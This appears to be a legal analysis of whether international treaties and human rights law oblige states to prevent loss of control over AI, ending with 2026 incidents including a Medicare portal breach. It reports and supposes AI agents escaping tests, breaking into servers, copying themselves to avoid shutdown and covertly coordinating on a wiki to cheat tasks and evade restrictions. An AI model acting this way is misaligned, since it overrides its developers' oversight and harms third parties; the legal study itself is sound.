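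The Committee's practice supports a duty to act early less strongly than its general comment does. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Indigenous people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained about rising seas. As Druzin and colleagues say, the Committee considered a threat 10 to 15 years away. But the majority did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to take protective measures. The islanders won on other grounds, including their right to enjoy their culture. A state that hosts AI developers could also argue that it still has time, though Druzin and colleagues would reply that control over AI might disappear without warning.

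The basis for saying that a state can violate article 6 even if nobody dies is also narrower than it might seem. The Committee's note to that statement cites *Chongwe v. Zambia*, in which police shot and wounded an opposition politician. He survived, but by the time he complained, the danger to his life had already passed and was beyond dispute. Finding that a state violated article 6 by leaving a laboratory unregulated would go much further than that decision.

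Druzin and colleagues argue that courts should interpret the right to life so as to make it effective, and that it can't be effective against large, uncertain threats without precaution. They acknowledge that the Committee endorsed precaution "at least in the context of" environmental problems. Even "endorsed" slightly overstates the Committee's position, since states need only "pay due regard" to precaution. Their argument is a reasonable proposal for how the Committee should develop the law, but the Committee has not yet adopted it.

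The duty is easier to establish for smaller disasters than for extinction. Suppose an AI developer in State A reports to officials that its model sometimes copies itself to avoid shutdown. The state allows the release anyway, and the model later disables hospital systems. Even without the precautionary principle, officials could foresee from the report that an escaped model might disrupt essential services and that patients might die. A short delay for further tests would not have been a disproportionate burden. For extinction, officials would have only a disputed argument about what a much more capable system might do.

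In this respect the right to life complements the no-harm rule, which fits the most extreme scenarios best. The right also avoids the dispute over physical and digital harm, because the test is whether lives are at risk. But article 6 does not apply if the hospitals lose only their appointment records and no patient is ever in danger.

### People in other countries

Under article 2 of the Covenant, a state must respect and ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The patients in the hospital case live in another country. Whether the host state owes them anything depends on what "jurisdiction" means and on whether "and" means that a person must meet both conditions.

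In paragraph 63 of the general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee says that a state has jurisdiction over anyone "over whose enjoyment of the right to life it exercises power or effective control". This includes people abroad whose lives the state's activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The wording seems to have been new. According to the Committee's drafting record, Shany acknowledged that a document cited for an earlier version of the phrase did not contain it, and that it appeared elsewhere only in another paragraph of the same draft.

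Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory if the damage results from activities within it. Control over the activity is enough, even if the state has no control over the victims. Druzin and colleagues think this "clearly" applies to any threat to life, including AI. The reasoning does apply to AI, since a state can supervise a laboratory just as it can a factory. But the court was interpreting the American Convention on Human Rights, which the United States has never ratified.

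The European Court of Human Rights has refused to take the same approach. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal brought a complaint against Portugal and 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. The court held that the applicants were not within the jurisdiction of the other 32 countries, even though those countries' emissions affect people in Portugal. It would probably reject a claim against the United Kingdom on the same ground if a patient in France brought one because their hospital had lost its systems to a British company's model.

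*The United States' Position on the Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Obligations* describes human rights bodies as taking a "calibrated approach", in which a state's obligations abroad depend on the nature of the right and on how much control the state has over the territory, the individuals or the transaction. This approach is compatible with the argument that the right to life obliges states to act on the risk of losing control of AI, but does not establish it.

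Jurisdiction is the main obstacle when a model kills patients in one foreign country, but it largely stops being one in the scenario that worries Druzin and colleagues most, human extinction. A system that threatened everyone would also threaten the host state's own residents, who are within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction on any reading. If the host state has to protect them from extinction, it has to protect everyone else too. The main obstacle in that scenario is foreseeability.

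### The United States and China

Any legal duty to regulate frontier AI would do little good unless it bound the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but has long denied that it applies abroad. The State Department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010) records that in 1995 Conrad Harper, then the department's legal adviser, told the Committee that the Covenant "was not regarded as having extraterritorial application". The memorandum, written when Harold Koh held that post, concluded that the text did not require such a strict reading, but it was internal advice and did not change the official position. UN Geneva (2014) reported that in March 2014 the Committee's chair still found the American approach problematic and unclear. In 2017 the United States objected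 to the duties towards people abroad and the duties concerning private actors in the Committee's draft of General Comment 36.

A government that gave up the strictly territorial reading could still resist the AI argument, which depends on the duty to "ensure" the right to life. It could agree to "respect" that right abroad, meaning that its own agents must not kill people arbitrarily there, but deny that it must also protect people there from private companies.

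One version of the argument applies only to the United States and rests on what its government knew. In 2023 the White House updated its national plan for AI research and mentioned the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). On this view, the government cannot call a threat unforeseeable after putting it in writing, and it may already be violating article 6 by failing to license or supervise such development.

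The sentence in the plan is useful evidence that the government was aware of the danger, and a government that is aware of a danger should at least investigate it. It is weaker evidence that the danger was reasonably foreseeable in the legal sense, because a research plan lists possibilities that need study. A claimant would also have trouble bringing the case. The United States does not allow individuals to complain to the Committee. It does allow other states to complain, but one of them would have to be willing to accuse it, and the Committee could only make recommendations.

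China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so article 6 does not bind China by treaty. Druzin and colleagues would answer that the right to life is also customary law and binds every state. That is very probably true of the ban on arbitrary killing. But their argument works only if custom also includes a much broader duty to regulate companies in advance against a threat of unknown probability. Custom depends on what states do, and their own survey of AI regulation counts against them because it found that existing laws do not address the risk of extinction.

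China's government is aware of the problem. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, its representative described AI technologies as "uncertain, unexplainable". If China owed the duty, that statement would help to prove that it knew of the problem.

### A duty that calls for new rules

If the argument succeeds, states will have to legislate a good deal. Druzin and colleagues take the content of the duty from the European cases on dangerous activities. A state must regulate how the activity is licensed, set up, operated, secured and supervised, and require those in charge to protect people whose lives it might endanger. The state can choose how to do this. After a death, it must investigate and hold those at fault to account. Druzin and colleagues add that developers who go ahead knowing that they cannot predict a system's effects should bear more responsibility. They don't say what a licence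 for AI development should require, and they invite others to work that out.

This supports the claim that existing law requires preventive action, at least where deaths are foreseeable, but not the sufficiency argument, because the existing duty is largely a duty to write rules that most states do not yet have. For a state acting alone, a defender of sufficiency could fairly reply that the missing rules belong in national law, and that the state can pass an AI statute without any new category of international law.

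Druzin and colleagues describe companies and countries as caught in an arms race in which nobody can slow down unilaterally, which is a reason to doubt that states can manage alone. If they are right, governments will keep their own rules weak for fear of falling behind, even though each has a duty to protect life. Druzin and colleagues respond by invoking a duty to co-operate. They cite a 2001 order in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant and devise measures to deal with them. But that order covered only two neighbours and required much less than a common limit on AI development would.

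Silja Vöneky, a law professor at the University of Freiburg, accepts the human rights duty and also wants new treaties. In September 2026 she told Sonntagsblatt, a German Protestant newspaper, that states must regulate to reduce massive risks, including risks whose probability is low or unclear. She also said that advanced AI, unlike other high-risk technologies, has no international treaty of its own, and that the law on who pays for cross-border damage is very unclear. She wants states to start negotiating now and to include rules on liability. She suggested the Antarctic Treaty as a model, because its parties allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. She thinks a group of like-minded states could begin without the United States and China, though she would prefer to have both. She also thinks international lawyers could draft such a treaty fairly easily once governments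 had agreed on its aims, but that the political will is missing.

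## How far can existing treaties be read to cover loss of control?

Vöneky wants states to write a new treaty on advanced AI. Several existing treaties already deal with things an escaped AI system might do, such as making a pathogen, flying an aircraft or breaking into a hospital's computers. States wrote most of these treaties without AI in mind, so how much they cover depends on how broadly international law allows lawyers to interpret them.

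### The rules of interpretation

The rules for interpreting treaties are in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work. *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* (2017) reproduces the text of Article 31, which requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their "ordinary meaning" in their context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement about the treaty that all the parties made when they concluded it.

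The reader must also take account of three things outside the text:

- later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means;
- later practice, if it shows that the parties agree on the meaning;
- other rules of international law that apply between them.

The International Law Commission classes later agreements and practice by a treaty's parties as "authentic" means of interpretation. Interpreters also take into account other relevant rules of international law, which could help with AI because a lawyer can use the no-harm rule to work out what a treaty means by, say, "necessary measures".

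Article 32 lets a reader consult the drafting records and the circumstances in which states made the treaty, either to confirm a meaning or to settle one that article 31 leaves ambiguous, obscure or absurd. The International Law Commission says that the two articles belong to one framework and that lawyers must read them together. Under article 33, when a treaty has authentic versions in several languages, each has equal authority unless the parties agreed otherwise. Where the versions differ, the reader looks for the meaning that best reconciles them.

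The International Court of Justice treats the rules of interpretation in articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention as customary international law, so they also bind states that have not joined it. The Court has applied them to Nicaragua, which had not joined, and to a treaty from 1858. By the same reasoning, they apply to the United States, which signed the Convention but never ratified it.

### How "commerce" came to include tourists

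That 1858 treaty concerned the San Juan River, where dredging and a road built alongside led to the 2015 decisions on impact assessment. The treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the river and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would let Costa Rican boats carry goods but not tourists. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce" and argued that commerce covered almost any dealings between people, including trips by officials to provide schooling and health care.

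The International Court of Justice (2009) rejected Nicaragua's translation of *objetos* as goods, first because the rest of the sentence made no sense on that reading. The treaty also used *objetos* elsewhere to mean purposes, and an unratified treaty from the year before had used a different phrase for goods. In 1887 both countries had submitted English translations that read "for the purposes of commerce".

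Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 the word "commerce" meant trade in goods only. The Court held that the present meaning applied, even if Nicaragua was right about the old one. The Court presumes that states intended a generic term's meaning to evolve when that meaning was likely to change and the treaty was meant to last for a very long time. "Commerce" refers to a whole class of activity and the treaty had no end date, so Costa Rican boats could carry paying tourists.

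This method, called evolutionary interpretation, does not apply to every old treaty term. The Court recalled that it had kept the original meaning of "dispute" in a treaty of 1836 and of "centre of the main channel" in an agreement of 1890.

The Court also refused to read Costa Rica's right narrowly just because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic noted that the Court gave little weight to its own earlier statements that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed lightly (*Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation*, Opinio Juris, 2009). If a host state argued that treaties touching on the supervision of AI laboratories should be read narrowly because such supervision is a domestic matter, the Court would probably reject that argument too.

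The Court rejected part of Costa Rica's claim. It reasoned that the parties would have had no reason to include the word "commerce" if it covered nearly all navigation, so official boats providing public services fell outside the right of navigation.

### What interpretation cannot supply

The judgment enlarged a right that the treaty already granted. It gives no support for adding an obligation that the parties never made.

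The International Court of Justice set a limit on treaty interpretation in a 1950 advisory opinion on the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The treaties provided for three-member commissions to settle disputes, but the three governments refused to appoint their members. The UN Secretary-General could choose the third member if the two sides could not agree on one. The Court held that he could not use this power to create a two-member commission, even though the treaties would otherwise have no working way to settle the dispute. It said its duty was to interpret the treaties, not to revise them.

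To apply an old treaty to loss of control, a lawyer has to show that its words, in their present meaning, describe what the system has done, and that the host state promised in the treaty to do something about it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Suppose an escaped AI agent is still pursuing a medical research goal without supervision. It orders genetic material from several suppliers and pays a contract laboratory to assemble a dangerous virus.

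Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from ever developing, producing or acquiring biological agents, "whatever their origin or method of production", of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This covers a virus designed by software as well as one designed by a scientist. The prohibition does not depend on hostile intent, though the article's separate prohibition on weapons and delivery equipment does. A state with such a virus on its territory could still argue that a small sample had a peaceful justification, since laboratories study dangerous viruses to make vaccines.

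Because the state itself has not made the virus, the more useful provision is article IV. It requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" such production in its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. "Necessary" is a generic term and the treaty is of unlimited duration, so the presumption from the San Juan judgment fits well. Measures that were enough in 1972 may not be enough when software can order the parts of a virus online.

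A lawyer could argue that the necessary measures under article IV now include screening orders for genetic material, because an order is a direct step towards production. It is harder to argue that they include testing AI models for biological skills before release. A model is neither a biological agent nor a toxin, and many models with such skills will never produce either. But if a state learned that a model had tried to order a pathogen during testing, article IV would arguably require the state to act on that model.

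The parties to a treaty can interpret it more broadly than a court can, by agreeing on what it means. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention the use of biological weapons, but in 1996 the parties' review conference declared that using them would in effect violate it. A future conference could declare that Article IV covers pathogens that AI systems make without being instructed to.

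The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. If an uncontrolled AI agent had a nerve gas made and no person intended any permitted use for it, the exception would not seem to apply. The lack of human intention makes most rules hard to apply to loss of control, but here it would bring the gas within the treaty. Article VI requires each state party to adopt the measures needed to ensure that toxic chemicals in its territory are produced and used only for permitted purposes, regardless of who or what makes them. This reading follows the treaty's wording closely, but it is untested.

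The ban on chemical weapons is harder to apply if an AI agent breaks into a chemical plant and opens the valves. The plant's owner kept chlorine there for a lawful industrial purpose, and a release that no person meant as an attack looks more like an industrial accident than the use of a chemical weapon.

### Epidemics and pilotless aircraft

If the virus escaped from the laboratory and spread, the International Health Regulations of 2005 would apply regardless of what had made it, because they define a disease as a harmful illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source". A state that assesses an event in its territory as a possible public health emergency of international concern must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. The state would not first have to find out whether an AI system was responsible, which could take months.

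A broader reading would start the duty to notify when the AI system escaped. The Regulations define an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and a virus-designing agent loose on the internet arguably creates one. But wars, floods and power cuts do too, so the definition would exclude very little if such a remote potential were enough. The San Juan judgment weighs against readings that give a treaty's limiting words no effect. The duty to notify also depends on a risk to other states from the international spread of disease. The hospital case does not meet this condition, because the loss of appointment records may harm patients but does not spread disease across borders.

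Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, comes closest to imposing a duty to keep a machine under control. A pilotless aircraft may not fly over another state's territory without that state's special authorisation. Each party must also ensure that pilotless flights in regions open to civil aircraft are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft".

If a cargo drone's software stopped accepting commands and carried it across a border into airline routes, the host state could not excuse itself by saying that nobody was directing the drone, because it had undertaken to see that such flights were controlled. It would also have more trouble pleading reasonable efforts than under the no-harm rule, since the article describes a result. This reading requires little evolutionary interpretation because the drafters, though they knew nothing of machine learning,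 expressly described flight without a pilot.

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention applies only to pilotless aircraft, so it clearly does not cover an AI agent moving between servers. Its duty of control protects other civil aircraft but not people on the ground, and the convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft.

### Cybercrime without a criminal

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, may not cover the hospital case. Article 7 requires states to make it a crime to access a computer system "without right", as the agent did when it entered the hospitals' servers, but the negotiating text in the Cyber Policy Portal limits the offence to access "committed intentionally".

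Nobody at the company intended the agent to enter those servers. The agent may have behaved as though it intended to, but a court cannot convict an AI agent, because it is not a person. The convention's article on the liability of companies and other legal persons does not solve the problem either, because it concerns their participation in the convention's offences, and here there may have been no offence.

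"Computer system" and "access" are generic terms whose meaning can evolve. A prosecutor might also try to read "intentionally" broadly, arguing that a company intends an AI's escape if it runs a test knowing that an escape is almost certain. Some national courts might accept that. But to convict a company that merely took a risk, a court would have to ignore the requirement of intent that the negotiators wrote into article 7. States can make such carelessness a crime under their own law, but article 7 does not require them to.

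Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe the convention as technologically neutral and say it can apply to new technologies if the elements of an offence are present. This is true of a person who sends an AI agent to rob a bank, but in the hospital case, intention is missing.

The convention is also a long way from being in force, which will happen 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories and three parties in July 2026: Azerbaijan, Qatar and Viet Nam. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 signatories by early December, but still only three ratifications. China has signed but the United States has not. Azerbaijan's reservation to article 7, recorded in the Dutch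 Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, limits criminal liability to people who breach security measures to obtain data or who have some other "dishonest or criminal intent".

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is older and already in force. It is open to countries outside the Council's 46 member states and had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The Council's *Guidance Note on the notion of “computer system”* explains that the drafters used technology-neutral language so that the offences would cover future technologies. But the convention's offence of illegal access also requires intention.

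The parties to the Budapest Convention keep its terms up to date through a committee that issues guidance notes on how particular articles apply to new problems such as botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025) describes them as the parties' "common understanding" of the treaty, so a lawyer could treat them as later agreements or practice under article 31 of the Vienna Convention. The committee also has a working group on AI, whose options include drafting Council of Europe guidance. A note could confirm that someone who sends an AI agent to break into a system commits illegal access, but the parties would have to amend the treaty to cover an agent that nobody sent.

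These treaties would still help the police investigating the hospital intrusion. On the first day, nobody would know whether a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped agent had taken over the servers. Both conventions let investigators ask other countries to preserve and share electronic evidence, and suspicion of a crime is enough to make the request. Even if the records then showed that no person was behind the intrusion, the investigators could already have identified the company and the machines involved. The neighbouring state would need that information for a claim under the no-harm rule.

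Governments are discussing a protocol to the UN convention, with a UN meeting planned for January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla report that Russia proposes offences for the criminal use of AI, and that China wants to criminalise using AI to spread false information deliberately. China would also make some service providers liable if they should have known that their services were being used for crime, but a person would still have to have committed the crime. None of these proposals deals with loss of control.

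The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want proof of a need before anyone adds offences. Under the British test, a government must show that the convention is insufficient and that other international frameworks leave a genuine gap. A government could show fairly easily that the convention does not cover the hospital case. It would have more trouble showing that a new offence is the remedy, unless it wanted to punish people who run dangerous systems carelessly.

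### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI in 2024 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies to AI explicitly, so it needs no evolutionary reading. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in a Council of Europe document on the working group, includes systems that pursue "explicit or implicit objectives" with varying levels of autonomy. An agent that acts on a goal nobody gave it is still an AI system under this definition.

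The convention's most relevant duty is in article 16, which requires parties to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Loss of control is such a risk wherever it endangers people's lives or health. The duty therefore applies before any harm occurs, and it concerns the AI system itself, regardless of what the system might damage. The convention does not define loss of control or specify how to prevent it, so a party would have wide discretion over containment and shutdown.

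Three exclusions in article 3 remove much of what worries people about frontier AI:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

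The research exclusion matters most for the hospital case, because the company was testing its agent in a sealed environment. The company's government would say that a sealed test could not interfere with anyone's rights. The neighbour would answer that the convention refers to potential interference, and that a test of hacking skill has that potential if the agent might escape. This answer became more persuasive after OpenAI's models left their test environment in July 2026. But a government that sincerely believed the environment was secure could still argue that it had no reason to treat the test as an exception to the exclusion.

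Another difficulty is that the convention does not require parties to apply its principles and obligations to private companies. Each party must address the risks from private AI activities, but it can do so through "other appropriate measures" instead. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records the choices of three signatories. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. The EU's declaration does not mention training models or testing them before release.

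None of this binds anyone as treaty law yet, because the convention is not in force. It had 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. The EU ratified it in May 2026, and the Dutch database showed no other ratifications in late October. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states.

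### Causes and effects

| Treaty | Words relied on | Scenario covered | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" | An uncontrolled agent has a pathogen made that has no peaceful justification | The escape itself; harm that involves no biological agent or toxin |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" | An agent has a nerve gas made and no person intends a permitted use | Probably the release of industrial chemicals by an agent that takes over a plant |
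| International Health Regulations | "irrespective of origin or source" | A disease that an AI system created may spread across borders | The period before there is a health event; loss of data or services without a risk that disease will spread |
| Chicago Convention, article 8 | "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft" | A civil drone stops obeying its operator and endangers airliners | People on the ground; state aircraft; AI systems that fly nothing |
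| UN Convention against Cybercrime (not in force) | "when committed intentionally" | A person uses an AI agent to break into a system | An agent that breaks in without anyone intending it |
| Council of Europe AI convention (not in force) | Article 16, on measures against the risks of AI systems | A system that is available for use, or a test that could interfere with rights, escapes control | National security and defence; most research before release |

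Apart from the AI convention, these treaties mostly deal with the effects of losing control. A pathogen, a toxic chemical, an outbreak or an intrusion triggers a state's duties under them, whether or not people could still direct the system that caused it. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention does address whether a machine is under control, but it applies only to aircraft.

A duty to prevent an effect can require a state to deal with the cause, as when a duty to prevent floods requires it to inspect dams. Under article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that knows a model tends to order pathogens may therefore have to contain it. But this reasoning only covers known routes to a particular harm. It would not oblige the government to contain a model that had shown it could evade shutdown but had no tendency to order pathogens, even though that model might later damage banks,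 power stations or something nobody had thought of.

In the hospital case, none of these treaties now in force would have required the host state to inspect the test or stop the agent, although the Budapest Convention would help the police find out where the agent came from. The AI convention might have required the host state to assess the test if the convention had been in force, the state had joined it and the research exclusion had not applied. For now, the argument that international law requires states to keep AI systems under control rests mainly on the no-harm rule, or on the duty to protect life under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

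## What do the existing rules say about the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents built by American companies broke into other organisations' computers several times without being told to. The damage was small compared with the hospital case, but these incidents have real dates, witnesses and documents, so a lawyer can use them to test how far the existing rules go.

### The incidents

In May, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes more than 15,000 edits in which the agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks before outside researchers published the story on 4 September.

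In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents took control of some servers at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI tools and data. Days later, according to Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had compromised three organisations, which it did not name, during misconfigured tests. Anthropic reported a fourth incident on 9 September.

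Some of these incidents are poor tests of international law. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both in the United States, so no other state has grounds for complaint unless the agents did damage on servers abroad. Because Anthropic did not name the organisations, the public cannot tell whether its models reached systems in another country. The agents on DseWiki did, and Germany is among the governments that consider due diligence binding in cyberspace, but its complaint would concern a minor harm, unwanted messages on a public wiki.

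The Medicare breach is the best test because the agent entered a foreign government's own system.

### How the Medicare breach unfolded

OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then copied unpublished statistics and internal files from a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the statistics were aggregated and that the government believes the agent saw no personal data.

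Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the following chronology, in Australian time, from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
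| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has the vulnerability |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after the email. Albanese announced it on 24 September.

OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Thinkable Review mentions some doubt about whether this was a hack or the model only read published information, but that doubt is hard to sustain given OpenAI's description.

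Suppose Australia brought a claim against the United States, which is the host state because OpenAI is based there.

### Was Australia's sovereignty violated?

Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) applies states' duty to respect one another's sovereignty to AI, and includes the Medicare breach among its examples. She assumes that this duty exists in customary law, but acknowledges a "lingering debate" about it. Following the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, she writes that a state can violate the duty either by infringing another state's territorial integrity or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to that state's government.

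Australia's claim fails before either becomes relevant, because OpenAI is a private company and its agent's conduct does not count as conduct of the United States. Van Benthem describes the incidents so far as matters between companies, or between companies and governments, but she expects that similar incidents might soon affect relations between states.

Suppose a US health agency had sent the agent. The agency is an organ of the state, so its conduct would be easy to attribute to the United States. Australia could say that the agent had entered a server on its territory, run instructions there and created a small test file. The United States would reply that nothing broke and that Medicare kept working. Copying another government's unpublished files also looks much like espionage, which governments tend not to treat as a violation of sovereignty in itself. Australia would have to argue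 that unauthorised entry alone violates sovereignty, a reasonable position that might not prevail.

### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

The health agency in this variation would also say that it asked for statistics and never wanted a break-in. Van Benthem asks whether the obligations that protect sovereignty require intent or some other mental element. In her example, a state uses an AI model to defend itself and, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, the model carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. She looks for the elements of these obligations in governments' published positions on cyberspace.

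Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, whether a state must be at fault depends on the obligation it is accused of breaching. Russell Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) examines one such obligation, article 2(4) of the UN Charter. It deals with AI systems that states themselves deploy, such as a drone that kills the wrong person because its facial recognition is faulty.

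Most scholars who write about the use of force think that a state breaches article 2(4) only if it acts intentionally. Buchan distinguishes three versions of this view:

- Specific intent: the state must mean to strike the particular target that it hits.
- Hostile intent: the state must mean to use force against the country that it hits, though it may hit the wrong target there. Buchan finds this version the most common among scholars who have considered the question.
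- General intent: the state must mean to use force against somebody, and it is then responsible wherever the force lands.

A missile that launched itself because of a malfunction would breach article 2(4) on none of them.

Buchan rejects all three and argues that a state is responsible for the force its conduct causes, even if it was not at fault. One of his examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when the pilots were using outdated maps. China said that the bombing broke international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". But China did not cite article 2(4), and neither did Russia or Iraq, which complained of a violation of the Charter. Buchan concedes this and infers that they had the ban on force in mind. The inference is plausible, but three speeches in the Security Council are limited evidence for it.

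Buchan's evidence from cyberspace is better. None of the government statements he surveys makes intent or negligence a condition of a breach. Australia and New Zealand would consider a cyber operation's "intended or reasonably expected" effects. Buchan reads "reasonably expected" as a test of causation, which he thinks prevents his approach from making states responsible for every consequence of what they do. Under that approach, a government could not escape responsibility by pleading that it meant no harm, but it could still argue that nobody could reasonably have expected a search for health statistics to end in a break-in.

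Buchan's approach would change the outcome of the hospital case if the host state's army had been running the agent. He thinks that deleting data or disabling networks can amount to force if the effects are serious enough, so the army could have breached article 2(4) by accident. A breach of article 2(4) is a grave accusation to make over a software error, and Buchan accepts that governments may prefer to settle genuine mistakes through diplomacy.

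The Medicare breach would not be a use of force under any of these views. Buchan says that even placing software with attack capabilities in another state's systems is not a use of force, however large the intrusion.

His conclusion does not automatically apply to sovereignty. He accepts, for example, that the separate ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs requires intent. The Belgrade case offers some support for extending it, because China called the accidental bombing of its embassy "a gross violation of Chinese sovereignty", although it was using the term loosely, since the embassy stood on Yugoslav territory. If a US agency had sent the agent, the agency's good intentions would probably not have been a complete defence. But no US agency sent it, so Australia has to rely on what the United States failed to prevent.

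### Was the harm significant?

The no-harm rule requires a risk of significant harm, and statements by Australia's own leaders would make that harder to show. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese says the direct implications were "minor", though he still considers the incident serious. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called it "relatively minor".

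The agent took aggregate statistics, file names, and parts of programs and settings. According to Arab48, the Associated Press reported that the information later became public. If officials published it themselves, keeping it secret cannot have mattered much.

Australia could also cite the cost of its response, since analysts worked overnight and several agencies then spent weeks on a review. But every intrusion costs something to investigate, so if that cost were enough, the word "significant" would exclude almost nothing. Another obstacle is that the harm was not physical. The breach also did not threaten anyone's life, so Australia could not rely on the right to life.

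A better argument is that legal duties depend on the risk of an activity and not only on how one episode turned out. OpenAI was running agents that could reach the internet and break into servers. In June one of them copied statistics, and in July hundreds of them seized part of another company's infrastructure. Australia could argue that this kind of testing required an assessment of the danger to other countries, and that the United States should have ensured that someone made one. It could cite the case about Costa Rica's road, but it would be asking the Court to extend the duty to assess beyond environmental harm.

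### What did the United States know, and when?

Australia would have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the danger in June. That would be difficult, because none of the following incidents was in the news that month. OpenAI did not detect the breach until August. The Hugging Face intrusion, which made escaped agents a public issue, happened about a month after the agent entered the portal. The activity on DseWiki had started in May, but OpenAI had not disclosed it. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) also reports that in May OpenAI's models tried to breach a university's digital library and a public data site, both in the United States. The attempts became public only later, through the research lab Transluce.

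A regulator who asked the right questions could also have learned how OpenAI was supervising its agents. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in unexpected ways. Since OpenAI found the June breach only by reviewing old records, it evidently had no effective alarm at the time. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, points out in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that a developer can take the simple precaution of disconnecting the computer from the internet.

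Due diligence obliges a state to look for such dangers. Australia could also cite the International Bar Association's report that the Trump administration largely dismantled its predecessor's AI measures, which had sought stronger safeguards. A government may change its policy, but it cannot then use the lack of rules as an excuse. The United States would answer that those measures might not have caught an agent looking up drug spending, and that it has never accepted a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

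The claim about US knowledge is weak for June, because no account cited here describes an American official learning of the breach before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. It would be much stronger for an incident after July, because by then the United States knew that AI agents being tested could escape and attack real systems.

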